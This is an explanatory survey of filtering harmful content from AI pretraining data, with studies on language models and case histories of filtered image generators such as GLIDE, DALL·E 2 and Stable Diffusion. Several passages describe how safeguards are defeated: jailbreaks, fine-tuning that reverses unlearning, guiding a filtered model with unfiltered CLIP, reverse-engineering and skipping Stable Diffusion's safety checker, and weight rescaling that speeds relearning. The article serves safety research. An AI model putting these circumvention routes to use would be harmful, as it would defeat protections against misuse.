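# Filtering Harmful Content from Pretraining Data: Protection Against Misuse and Loss of Capability

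## How training data is filtered and how the results are judged

Pretraining data filtering means removing chosen material from a collection of text or images (a corpus) before a developer first trains an AI model on it. Developers filter for copyright, privacy and quality, among other reasons. Some also filter for safety, so that the model never acquires an ability somebody could misuse, such as helping with a biological weapon or producing fake nude pictures of real people. The alternative is to train on everything and add protections afterwards, which are called post-hoc safeguards. Most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026). Researchers still disagree about how much better filtering resists misuse than post-hoc safeguards do, and about how much useful ability it removes along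 with the harmful kind.

### From corpus to model

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are used to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text. Pretraining sets those numbers. The training program takes text from the corpus, checks the probability the model gave to the token that really came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. This lowers the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss on a token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred. Over billions or trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and skills that help it predict text, without anyone selecting them individually. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says this stage takes weeks or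 months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

A text-to-image diffusion model learns from captioned pictures how words relate to appearance. The training program adds random noise to a picture, and the model estimates that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the true noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt. Many of these models use a text encoder, the part that reads the caption, that an earlier project trained on a separate corpus, so filtering the pictures may not change the encoder's training data.

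Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, followed the usual pattern: a program scores every document for harmfulness, the developer discards those above a threshold, and training starts from scratch on the rest. They tried several scoring methods. The one that needed the least computation was a list of suspicious names. Others were a simple classifier that looks at pairs of words, a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and a large model prompted with a written definition of harm. They also compared two models' predictions, reasoning that a model specialised in harmful text should predict such text better than an ordinary model does. Whatever the method, the deleted documents no longer affect the model's weights. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) point out in *DETER* that filtering gives a model no signal about how to behave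 on the missing subject, and its behaviour there emerges from the remaining text.

Researchers use "forget domain" for the subject a model should not learn and "retain domain" for everything it should keep. Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain and watched biology closely because it was the nearest part of the retain domain. Medicine was a harmless proxy for a dangerous subject, which they needed because they could not afford models large enough to show measurable dangerous skill.

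A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. A model that could write a racist joke but normally declines has the capability without the propensity. This difference affects what filtering can achieve. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the experiments so far and conclude that removing whole scientific or engineering domains can build durable safeguards, while removing text linked to simpler propensities, such as toxicity, does not.

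### Protection added after pretraining

Refusal training changes a model's propensity to comply with certain requests. The developer trains the pretrained model further, on examples or human ratings, until it declines them. The model keeps the underlying knowledge, and users look for wordings that get around the refusal (jailbreaks). In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers still bypassed safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

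Unlearning is further training meant to remove a capability that a model already has. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, pushes the model's internal activations on text from the unwanted domain towards a random direction while keeping its activations on other text close to their original values. Unlearning often looks thorough until someone fine-tunes the model, which means training it a little more on chosen data. According to the same update, fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse such techniques. Casper and colleagues give a slightly more favourable assessment, in which the best tamper resistance confirmed by outside testers is several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The inventors of these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples.

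Input and output classifiers are programs, separate from the model, that read the request or the answer and block it if it looks dangerous. An image safety checker similarly scores a generated picture and withholds it if the score is too high. These tools suit a closed-weight model, which people can reach only through the developer's service. They offer little protection for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them, and the developer can't recall the copies. Developers of open-weight models are therefore limited to safeguards built into the weights themselves. The property to look for in these safeguards is tamper resistance, meaning how much fine-tuning or other alteration a safeguard withstands before it fails. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) ranks strict filtering as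 the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far.

### Why filtering might last longer

The expectation goes back to research on what fine-tuning does inside a model. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) asked whether fine-tuning deletes an old ability or merely covers it. They used small models whose abilities they could control, and trained one to count how often the letter *a* occurs in a string before fine-tuning it to count *b*. In some of the fine-tuning data, *b* always occurred exactly once more than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one. The fine-tuned model seemed to have lost the ability to count *a*. Yet when the fine-tuning was gentle, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored much of that ability, and a simple readout from the middle layers could still recover the number.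 Jain and colleagues called what fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" over the original capability, which remains underneath.

They then tested models that write short children's stories, a task closer to ordinary language. Some models had learned to write plot twists and had then been fine-tuned to stop. A control model had never seen a twist in pretraining. All of them were then trained on stories with twists. In the two runs where the fine-tuned models started level with the control, 12% of their stories had a twist at the start. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned models had reached 44% and 56%, compared with 31% for the control. After 300 steps, they had reached 69% and 81%, compared with 44% for the control.

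By step 3,000 the control had caught up, reaching 81%, but it never caught up on the loss. The experiment therefore supports a modest version of the idea, that a model that never learned something takes longer to teach than one that learned it and then had it suppressed. The experiment used tiny models and tested a literary device, and the gap was partly temporary.

Later researchers applied the idea to dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes the wrapper finding at the start and gives it as a reason to filter out dual-use biology. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) states the hypothesis in its strongest form, that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

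However, an attacker does not need to reactivate a capability if it is easy to teach the model afresh. The capability may also emerge from the data left after filtering. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, warns that a model might combine general chemistry with unrelated optimisation techniques to help with a harmful synthesis, though neither subject is a problem by itself.

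Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They prove that the absence of information in a model cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning, because the speed also depends on how the weights encode the model's behaviour. For example, if a model's output is the product of two weights, *a* and *b*, the output is 1 when both weights are 1 and also when *a* is 8 and *b* is 1/8. No user could tell these two versions apart, but a small training step changes the output by an amount proportional to *a*² + *b*², which is 2 in the first version and about 64 in the second. The second version therefore begins to relearn about 32 times as fast.

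Language models have the same freedom in their attention layers, where two sets of weights multiply each other, and an attacker can rescale those weights with almost no effort. Rosati and colleagues report that after such a rescaling, a filtered model relearned its training questions about as fast as an unfiltered model that had not been rescaled. The hypothesis therefore has to be tested with measurements that include attackers who know this trick.

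### What a filter catches and what it discards

Three rates describe a filter's accuracy. Recall is the share of target documents it removes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless documents it removes, and precision is the share of removed documents that were targets.

A hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 documents, 1% of which belong to the forget domain, contains 10,000 targets and 990,000 harmless documents. A filter with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate would remove 9,500 targets and miss 500. It would also remove 49,500 harmless documents (5% of 990,000). Despite the high recall and low false positive rate, only 9,500 of the 59,000 removed documents would be targets, a precision of about 16%.

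The precision is low because targets are rare. If *p* is the share of targets in the corpus, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, precision equals *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The same filter would have a precision of 95% on a test set that is half targets, but only about 2% on a corpus where one document in a thousand is a target.

Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. The rates in this table are invented too, but the pattern is general.

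| Score needed for removal | Recall | False positive rate | Targets left | Harmless documents lost | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 1% | 2,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| Medium | 95% | 5% | 500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| Low | 99% | 15% | 100 | 148,500 | 6% |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 1,500 more targets and removes about 26 harmless documents for each additional target. Moving to the low threshold catches another 400, but removes about 250 harmless documents for each. Whether that loss is justified depends on how little text a model needs to learn the subject. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, require more extensive filtering. Real corpora also contain hundreds of millions of documents. In a corpus of 500 million, the medium threshold would leave 250,000 targets.

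A second check on the flagged documents could make the filter more precise. If it had the same rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, the two together would remove 9,025 targets and only 2,475 harmless documents, a precision of 78%. This calculation makes two strong assumptions: that the mistakes are independent, and that a classifier does as well on the corpus as it did on its test. A classifier's test score is weak evidence of how filtering with it will affect a model. Chen and colleagues found that a large prompted model was their best classifier on synthetic test documents, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.96. But when they added it as a second step after their fine-tuned classifier, the resulting filter slightly increased the harmful capability instead of reducing it. They suspect that real documents differ too much from the synthetic ones.

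### Four costs

Scoring the corpus takes compute. O'Brien and colleagues used less than 1% of their training compute on it, but Chen and colleagues could not run their best-scoring classifier over the whole corpus because it would have taken too much. Correcting a mistake takes more compute than the scoring does. Casper and colleagues observe that a bad filter may become apparent only at the end of a long training run, when the remedy is to train again from scratch.

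Filtering also removes harmless documents, 49,500 of them in the example. If those errors were random, the corpus would merely shrink by about 5%. But Casper and colleagues list biases in content moderation and the many languages of the internet among the obstacles to good filtering, so the errors may disproportionately affect particular groups of writers or languages that already have little text.

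Even a perfect filter would damage a model's knowledge of related, harmless subjects. Text about pathogens also helps a model learn about vaccines, and text about cyberattacks helps it learn to defend computers. The Frontier Model Forum expects removing all such dual-use material to severely reduce a model's usefulness in science, medicine and security. Scores averaged over many subjects can hide this damage, so Chen and colleagues reported results for chemistry and biology separately from those for prose, code and mathematics.

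The remaining worry is that filtering makes a model's behaviour harder to control, because a model that knows nothing about a subject may fail to recognise requests it should refuse. Rathi and Radford cite earlier studies in which models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text were harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. They doubt that this applies to a body of knowledge such as medicine, where a model only has to distinguish familiar material from unfamiliar material.

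### Three tests of protection

The simplest test is to prompt the model with questions from the forget domain and score its answers. On multiple-choice questions, researchers need to allow for guessing. Chen and colleagues subtract the chance score from both models' scores before dividing one by the other. With four options, chance gives 25%, so a fall from 45% to 35% is a loss of half the knowledge. However, a model that lacks a capability and a model with a wrapper hiding it can give equally bad answers to prompts.

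Adversarial fine-tuning, in which an outsider trains the model further to restore what the developer removed or suppressed, can separate the two. It measures the compute, data and skill needed to bring the filtered model level with one trained on the complete data. Glarou and Jaggi count the tokens of medical articles that an attacker, using the best learning rate, must train on before the filtered model's loss on other medical articles falls to that of an unfiltered model. A filtered model with about a billion parameters needed roughly 100,000 tokens, compared with some 20 billion in pretraining. Part of that quick recovery may come from learning the style of medical articles rather than medicine, because the unfiltered model had no such extra training.

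The figure is still a useful reminder that "durable" can overstate the protection. Casper and colleagues similarly point out that even an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Nobody yet knows how much the difficulty of finding suitable data would hinder an attacker.

The third test supplies the missing information. The researcher puts a textbook chapter or a paper into the prompt, or gives the model a search tool, and asks again. Filtering was unlikely to do well on this test because it removes stored knowledge but leaves the ability to read. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in this way. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody seems to have measured on realistic tasks whether a model that lacks knowledge of a field is also worse at searching for information about it, as human novices are.

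### The unfiltered twin

Measuring a filter's effect requires comparing the filtered model with the same model trained on the complete data. Suppose a filtered model answers 30% of a set of virology questions correctly. The filter had almost no effect if the unfiltered model would have answered 31%, and a large effect if it would have answered 60%. A model from another company is not an adequate substitute, because it also differs in size, training time, architecture and the rest of its corpus, and any of these could explain a gap. Published descriptions seldom help because, as Casper and colleagues complain, they often omit how much data the developer removed.

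Filtering shortens the corpus, and a model trained on less text may be worse at everything for that reason alone, so a fair comparison requires training the filtered and unfiltered models on the same amount of text. Chen and colleagues drew their filtered data from a larger pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues repeated part of the filtered corpus until the totals matched. Both methods isolate the effect of content, but using new text hides a drawback of filtering, since a developer who already uses all the good text available has nothing to replace the removed text with. Replacement text can also change the mix of subjects. If general web pages replace biology papers, the model loses some science that no one meant to remove. Two training runs on identical data also differ a little by chance, so a small gap between a single pair of models is weak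 evidence that filtering caused it.

Training a twin model that differs only in whether its data was filtered costs as much as training the original. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and few developers will spend that twice to measure a filter's effect. Most controlled comparisons therefore use small models and proxy subjects.

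## Case histories of filtered image generators

Between 2021 and 2024, OpenAI and Stability AI released several image generators trained on filtered pictures. Anyone can judge a picture, so users quickly found out what these models could no longer draw. Only OpenAI compared its filtered models with unfiltered ones, so for the other models it is much easier to say what users disliked than what caused it.

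### GLIDE without people

*GLIDE* (2021) described OpenAI's text-to-image diffusion model of the same name, which had 3.5 billion parameters. The researchers worried that the model would make disinformation and fake pictures of real people much easier to produce, so for public release they trained a 300-million-parameter version, GLIDE (filtered), on filtered data. They tried to remove all pictures of people, violent objects, and two hate symbols, the swastika and the Confederate flag.

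To find the people, the researchers labelled several thousand images by hand and passed three crops of each through CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture is close to a caption that fits it. They then trained a simple classifier on these embeddings to pick out the pictures with people, and set its threshold to miss fewer than 1% of those pictures. An early version missed some people who were poorly lit or partly hidden, and the researchers fixed this by using a more detailed version of CLIP.

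The researchers checked 1,024 further images and found nobody in the pictures that the classifier had passed. A check of that size can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that about one in 340 of the remaining pictures shows a person. OpenAI's model card says about 67 million captioned pictures remained after filtering, so nearly 200,000 of them could still have shown people. Any such pictures seem to have had little effect, since testers who tried prompts designed to defeat the filter never got a recognisable human.

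The researchers also trained an unfiltered model of the same size with the same settings. It was much better at combining unusual ideas, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. It also drew a more faithful orange triangle and recycling symbol, neither of which the filter had targeted. The researchers suspected that the filtered model had too few pictures to learn from, since the original collection held several hundred million. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of removing people from the effect of training on fewer pictures. According to the model card, GLIDE (filtered) had limited knowledge of anything involving people. OpenAI gave no scores for it because the usual test prompts involve people so often that the results would have been unfair to a model trained without them.

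OpenAI's researchers also found a partial way round their own filter. They used a public version of CLIP, trained on unfiltered data, to guide the filtered GLIDE model as it removed noise, and the pair produced some recognisable facial expressions and hateful images. The same CLIP model did roughly as well with an unrelated public image generator, so the filtered GLIDE model added little to what people could already do. However, filtering GLIDE's training data could not remove capabilities supplied by other models.

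The filtering soon affected users. A note on Replicate's *pyglide*, a hosted copy of the model, warned that many prompts could not work because OpenAI had filtered out all humans. LAION, a non-profit organisation that publishes open collections of captioned images, fine-tuned the model on more pictures, using computing time that Stability AI donated. For its second version, LAION used roughly 30 million more samples, nearly half as many as OpenAI's filtered corpus contained. It compared a third version with OpenAI's original on a prompt about people walking with umbrellas in the rain. LAION also filtered its own data, leaving images labelled as likely to be sexual and captions containing slurs out of the second version. It evidently objected to the breadth of OpenAI's filter rather than to filtering itself.

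### DALL·E 2 and the share of women

OpenAI used narrower filters for DALL·E 2, the closed-weight generator it introduced in 2022. It removed graphic violence and sexual content from the training data but kept images of people. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* explains that the company started with a few hundred examples for each category and improved its classifiers in rounds. Staff labelled images that a classifier had flagged, most of which were harmless, to reduce false positives. They also searched for images similar to harmful ones it had missed.

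OpenAI then set the filters' thresholds to catch nearly all the images they targeted, reasoning that it could teach a model something later but would struggle to make the model forget. The filters removed about 5% of the hundreds of millions of images, and OpenAI acknowledged that most of the removed images broke none of its rules.

To test the filter's effect, OpenAI trained two GLIDE models with identical settings, one on the complete data and one on the filtered data. When prompted for explicit or violent material, the filtered model generally produced less of it, though OpenAI did not publish figures. The filter also had an unintended effect. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model already drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

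OpenAI suggested two reasons: the original collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers may themselves have been biased. Either would make the filters remove more images of women than of men. Word counts in the captions supported this, as "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" only 6%. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, women's share would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. The change in the pictures of chief executives was much larger. The filters may have removed women unevenly across different kinds of picture, or training may have magnified a small imbalance, but a count over the whole corpus can't distinguish these explanations.

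The company corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a corpus is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes half the cats and three quarters of the dogs. Cats then make up two thirds of what is left. Counting the loss on every dog image twice restores the balance.

In a real corpus nobody can list all the affected categories in advance, so OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the complete data or the filtered data. If the classifier gives a probability *P* that the image came from the complete data, the image receives the weight *P* / (1 − *P*), so a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. When the classifier trains on equal numbers of images from both sources, this weight corrects for the filtering because it estimates how much more common such images were before it. OpenAI deliberately kept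 the classifier weak because a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule instead of the broad categories that the filter had thinned out.

With the weights applied, both words were within 1% of their original frequency, and a model fine-tuned on the weighted data behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples that had revealed the problem. But reweighting can strengthen only what is still in the corpus, so it could not have restored GLIDE (filtered)'s ability to generate people. It is also designed to reproduce the original data, in which most chief executives were already men. OpenAI addressed that imbalance separately. *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* describes a technique that the company applied whenever a prompt mentioned a person without specifying race or gender. Users were then 12 times as likely to say that the pictures included people of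 diverse backgrounds.

DALL·E 2 also provides some evidence on whether a smaller corpus is harmful in itself. OpenAI separately removed near-duplicates, which made up almost a quarter of the data. It compared models trained with and without them, and human judges slightly preferred the model trained without them. Removing a quarter of a corpus evidently need not harm a model if the removed images are redundant. GLIDE (filtered)'s orange triangles may therefore have suffered more from the loss of variety than from the smaller number of images, though GLIDE's filter removed a much larger share of the data.

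Users of DALL·E 2 reported biased pictures but could not fine-tune the model because they had no access to its weights. OpenAI kept filtering its training data and added other protections around the model. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) still discusses sexualised images of women and biases that the filtering classifier might have learned. It also lists refusals by ChatGPT, which writes prompts for the generator, among the additional safeguards.

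### Stable Diffusion 1 and its safety checker

Stability AI made the opposite choice in August 2022, when it released the weights of Stable Diffusion to the public. The developers had trained the model on parts of LAION-5B, a collection of 5.8 billion captioned images from the web. LAION had labelled images that were probably inappropriate but kept them in for research. *Safe Latent Diffusion*, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, points out that the developers of Stable Diffusion did not exclude them either.

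The protection was a safety checker, a separate program that examined each finished picture. Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, worked out from the public code how it operated. It calculated the picture's CLIP embedding, compared it with those of 17 fixed concepts, and blacked out the picture if it came too close to any of them. All 17 concepts were sexual, so the checker did not screen for violence or gore. It also blocked 8 of 15 harmless pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, but none when the researchers replaced him with Joe Biden or Penélope Cruz.

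Whoever ran the model could have left out even a more accurate checker, because it was a separate program from the open-weight model. Schramowski and colleagues tried the public website Lexica with examples they knew the checker would withhold, and the site generated them, apparently without restriction. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) also describes such checks as easy to circumvent once the weights are public. Rando and colleagues thought removing sensitive content from the training set would probably prevent misuse much better than any output filter, and Stability AI tried this the following month.

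### Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. LAION's detector gives every image a probability of being unsafe, and the developers set the cut-off for 2.0 at 0.1, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. An image could therefore be excluded even if it was rated far more likely to be safe than unsafe. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, said the reason was child protection, arguing that an open model could contain children or sexual material but not both, in comments reported in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Stability AI chose to remove sexual material, though other researchers later tried removing images of children instead.

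Fortune (2022) noted that Stable Diffusion 2 produced better and larger pictures but made celebrities and adult content harder to produce. Users called it "a step back" and "a regression", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted*. The loss of artists' styles angered them most. Many had been adding the name of Greg Rutkowski, an illustrator of fantasy games, to their prompts, and his name no longer had the desired effect.

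This complaint probably had little to do with the adult-content filter. In *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, Stability AI announced that it had also replaced the text encoder, OpenAI's CLIP, with OpenCLIP, which LAION had trained on its own data. The Algorithmic Bridge claimed that Stability AI had deleted artists' names from the captions. Mostaque denied this to users and said that OpenAI's undisclosed training data had contained many artists and celebrities that LAION's did not. Both accounts agree that the new encoder failed to connect the names with the pictures, but they differ on whether this was intentional. Comparing versions 1 and 2 could not show whether the filter or the encoder was responsible, because both had changed at once.

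In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), Stability AI said that its new dataset had greatly improved images of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes, but that the filter had drastically reduced the number of people in the data. For version 2.1, the company raised the cut-off from 0.1 to 0.98, so that the filter removed only images the detector rated as almost certainly unsafe, and trained the model further. It reported better anatomy and hands.

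The change from 2.0 to 2.1 is better evidence about the filter than the change from 1 to 2.0, since the encoder stayed the same. But 2.1 also added 220,000 training steps to the basic 2.0 model's 1.4 million, which might have improved the hands even with the old cut-off. To separate the effect of the filter from that of the extra training, Stability AI would have needed a second model trained for the same extra steps on the strictly filtered data.

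The repair also shows roughly how much training it takes to restore a broad category. The model card lists 2,048 images per step, so 220,000 steps come to about 450 million image views, including repeats. Adding one subject takes far fewer images. Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* describes DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method that needs only five to ten pictures of a particular person or object.

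Mostaque encouraged users to fine-tune whatever they missed back into the model. He compared Stable Diffusion to a pizza base that people could top as they liked and said, as OpenAI had, that adding content to a model is easier than removing it. For OpenAI this was a reason to filter strictly, since only OpenAI could add anything back to DALL·E 2, whereas anyone could modify Stable Diffusion because its weights were open. A group called Unstable Diffusion planned to raise money for models without restrictions. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, jrtayloriv asked for the removed images in order to train on them, in a post titled *Can you release a list of all images that were filtered out*. These plans and requests show plenty of demand for unfiltered models, but not how much data and computing a user needed to bring version 2.0 level with version 1 on sexual content, which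 would measure the filter's tamper resistance.

### Results on inappropriate prompts

Schramowski and colleagues built a test called I2P (inappropriate image prompts) from 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. They searched Lexica's collection of generated pictures for 26 keywords related to hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sex, shocking images and crime, and took the prompts behind the top results. Only 1.5% of the prompts were toxically worded. The test is therefore a better measure of how often a model produces offensive pictures unexpectedly than of how well it resists a determined user.

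The researchers generated ten pictures for each prompt and ran two classifiers on them, NudeNet to detect exposed genitals and Q16 to detect many kinds of inappropriate content. A picture counted as inappropriate if either classifier flagged it. The appendix to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) compared versions 1.4 and 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, and *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (Brack, Friedrich and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on four versions.

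| Version | Cut-off for unsafe images | Sexual prompts, Schramowski and colleagues | Sexual prompts, Brack and colleagues | All prompts, Brack and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | No filter | 35% | 29% | 38% |
| 1.5 | No filter | not tested | 29% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 29% | 23% | 36% |
| 2.1 | 0.1, then 0.98 | not tested | 22% | 35% |

In both studies, version 2.0 produced roughly a fifth fewer flagged pictures on sexual prompts than version 1.4. Brack and colleagues called this only a slight reduction, and filtering may not account for all of it. The researchers took the prompts from pictures that users had already made with Stable Diffusion and that matched offensive keywords. A different model with a different text encoder would probably produce somewhat fewer flagged pictures on such prompts even without filtering.

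Another test in the same appendix gave a much more favourable result. The researchers prompted each model with 50 country names, each followed by the word "body", and used NudeNet alone to count nude pictures. The share of nude pictures fell from 36% in version 1.4 to 12% in version 2.0.

The choice of classifier may explain part of the difference. Q16 flags many things besides nudity, and the researchers warn that it also flags some unobjectionable pictures. A filter could therefore remove most of the nudity and still leave many flagged pictures on the I2P test. However, *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* found that version 2.0 could still produce nudity, and *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) found the same for version 2.1. Schramowski and colleagues also point out that the developers had filtered the pictures but not the data used to train the text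 encoder.

Surprisingly, the share of flagged pictures did not rise with version 2.1, even though its final training stage admitted images that LAION's detector had rated as up to 98% likely to be unsafe. Most of the readmitted images may have been harmless, which fits Stability AI's statement that the old setting had produced too many false positives. If so, the strict cut-off had removed many pictures of people from the training data and gave almost no extra protection. But the test may also have been too crude to detect a small change.

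Both research groups, which shared several members, preferred to leave the training data largely alone and guide the model as it generated an image. Their methods push each step of noise removal away from a written description of unwanted content. In version 1.4, the strongest setting of Schramowski and colleagues' method cut the share of images flagged on sexual prompts from 35% to 6%, a far bigger reduction than filtering had achieved. In version 2.0, the same method cut it from 29% to 5%. These methods work only if the model has learned what the unwanted content looks like, so the researchers advised against removing all such material from the training data.

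That is a good argument for a company whose customers do not want to see offensive pictures. It is much weaker when the concern is deliberate misuse of an open-weight model, because anyone running the model can switch off the guidance as easily as the safety checker. The I2P figures can't show which approach works better against deliberate misuse, since none of the tests involved fine-tuning or trying to remove the protection.

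### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained more than 1,000 known images of child sexual abuse. Stable Diffusion was among the popular models trained on the dataset, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

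A thousand images in 5.8 billion is about one in six million. At that rate an ordinary classifier is almost useless on its own, because even with a false positive rate of 0.1% it would flag nearly six million harmless pictures. Investigators can find known abuse images much more precisely by comparing files with child-protection organisations' records, but this method does not find images missing from those records.

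LAION withdrew the collection and published a cleaned version in August 2024. This helped developers who had yet to train a model, but it could not change models that people had already downloaded. Thiel reported that version 1.5 remained the most popular model for making explicit pictures because users were dissatisfied with the later, more heavily filtered versions. Self-described AI safety experts wrote in the AI Incident Database (2024) that version 1.5 had disappeared from Hugging Face that year, and that they believed their questions had prompted the removal. Existing copies continued to work, so the filter in version 2.0 did not hinder anyone who already had version 1.5, however well it might have resisted fine-tuning.

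### Stable Diffusion 3 Medium

The argument about filtering and anatomy resumed in June 2024, when Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Users who asked for ordinary pictures of people, such as a woman lying on grass, often got twisted bodies and misplaced limbs. Many blamed the removal of nude pictures from the training data, reasoning that a model needs such pictures to learn how the parts of a body fit together.

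Version 2.0 makes it plausible that filtering contributed to the poor anatomy, but it does not support the narrower claim that removing sexual images was the cause. That version's filter had removed many pictures of clothed people by mistake, so its poor anatomy may have come from a shortage of images of people in general. OpenAI also filtered out sexual images, and when it compared its filtered and unfiltered models, it reported that the filtered one produced too few women. It did not report malformed bodies, though it does not seem to have tested anatomy specifically. Stable Diffusion 3 also had a new architecture and a new combination of text encoders. A fault in training, or a later adjustment to suppress sexual pictures, could have damaged its depiction of bodies too.

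Public complaints are good at revealing faults in filtered image generators, because thousands of people try prompts that no developer thought of. Complaints about Stable Diffusion 2.0 led Stability AI to loosen its filter within weeks. But it is hard to infer the cause of a fault from complaints when a developer has changed several things at once, and users who already resent a filter are likely to blame it first. Testing whether removing nude images causes a model to produce distorted bodies would require training the same model with and without those images, on equal numbers of pictures of people, and comparing how often each version misplaces limbs.

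## Image generators trained without pictures of children

Child-safety organisations recommend removing all pictures of children from training data to prevent AI-generated abuse imagery. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) tested this defence in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* by training otherwise identical models on filtered and unfiltered data. For legal and ethical reasons, they did not try to generate abuse imagery, but measured how easily a model could draw a harmless proxy, a child wearing glasses.

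### Why removing illegal pictures is not enough

Removing only the abuse images from the training data, as LAION tried to do when it cleaned its collection, may not be enough, because an image model can combine things it learned separately. US law defines child sexual abuse material as a depiction of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. A model that has learned what children look like from family photographs and what sexual conduct looks like from adult pornography may be able to produce such a depiction without having seen an illegal picture. To prevent this, a developer has to remove the pictures of children, the pornography, or both.

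Researchers have studied this ability with harmless pictures. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) describes models trained on four combinations of gender, hair colour and smile, then tested on combinations absent from the training data. Models with a continuous training objective, which diffusion models have, tended to do better than models that predict discrete pieces of a picture.

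In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained small diffusion models on simple shapes. Models trained on a few examples each of many combinations of attributes did better on new combinations than models trained on many examples of a few combinations. However, the models were poor at extending a single attribute beyond its range in the training data. After training on circles with a radius of 5 to 20 pixels, they could usually draw a circle with a radius of 24 pixels but not 27. If large generators behave similarly, a model trained on pictures of children and pictures of glasses should easily draw a child wearing glasses, while a model trained on pictures of adults but not children should struggle to draw a small child.

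That gives some reason to expect the defence to work. The child-safety organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing images of children from any dataset that contains adult sexual content, and OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow their recommendations. Stability AI instead removed adult sexual content from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, and OpenAI removed all images of people from the data for GLIDE (filtered). Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children because an age limit is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct", and because a generator that can't draw people is far less useful.

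### Finding the children

The researchers compared more than 20 automatic ways of detecting a child. Some searched captions for particular words, some estimated ages from faces, and others asked a language or vision model. Drawings, sculptures and partly visible bodies all counted as children, since a model could learn a child's shape from any of them. One test used about 10,000 hand-labelled pictures of people from CC3M, a collection of captioned web images. These were the detectors with the highest recall for each kind of evidence:

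| Evidence used | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption only | 58.8% | 5.9% | 66.7% |
| Picture only | 87.9% | 10.9% | 62.0% |
| Picture and caption | 93.9% | 35.0% | 35.2% |

The last detector flagged a picture if a vision model detected a child or if the caption contained any of a long list of words associated with children. The word search was crude because it also matched letters inside other words, such as "brat" in "celebration". Adding captions raised recall by six percentage points but tripled the false positive rate.

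The second collection, LAION-Face, contains 34.3 million pictures in which software had found a human face. The best detector on this collection had a recall of 92.4%, but running it on every picture would have cost about $23,400 and taken an estimated 11,920 days. The researchers therefore used the detector that did best on CC3M for both collections, although its recall on LAION-Face was only 87.3%. Running it still took eight high-end graphics processors nine days.

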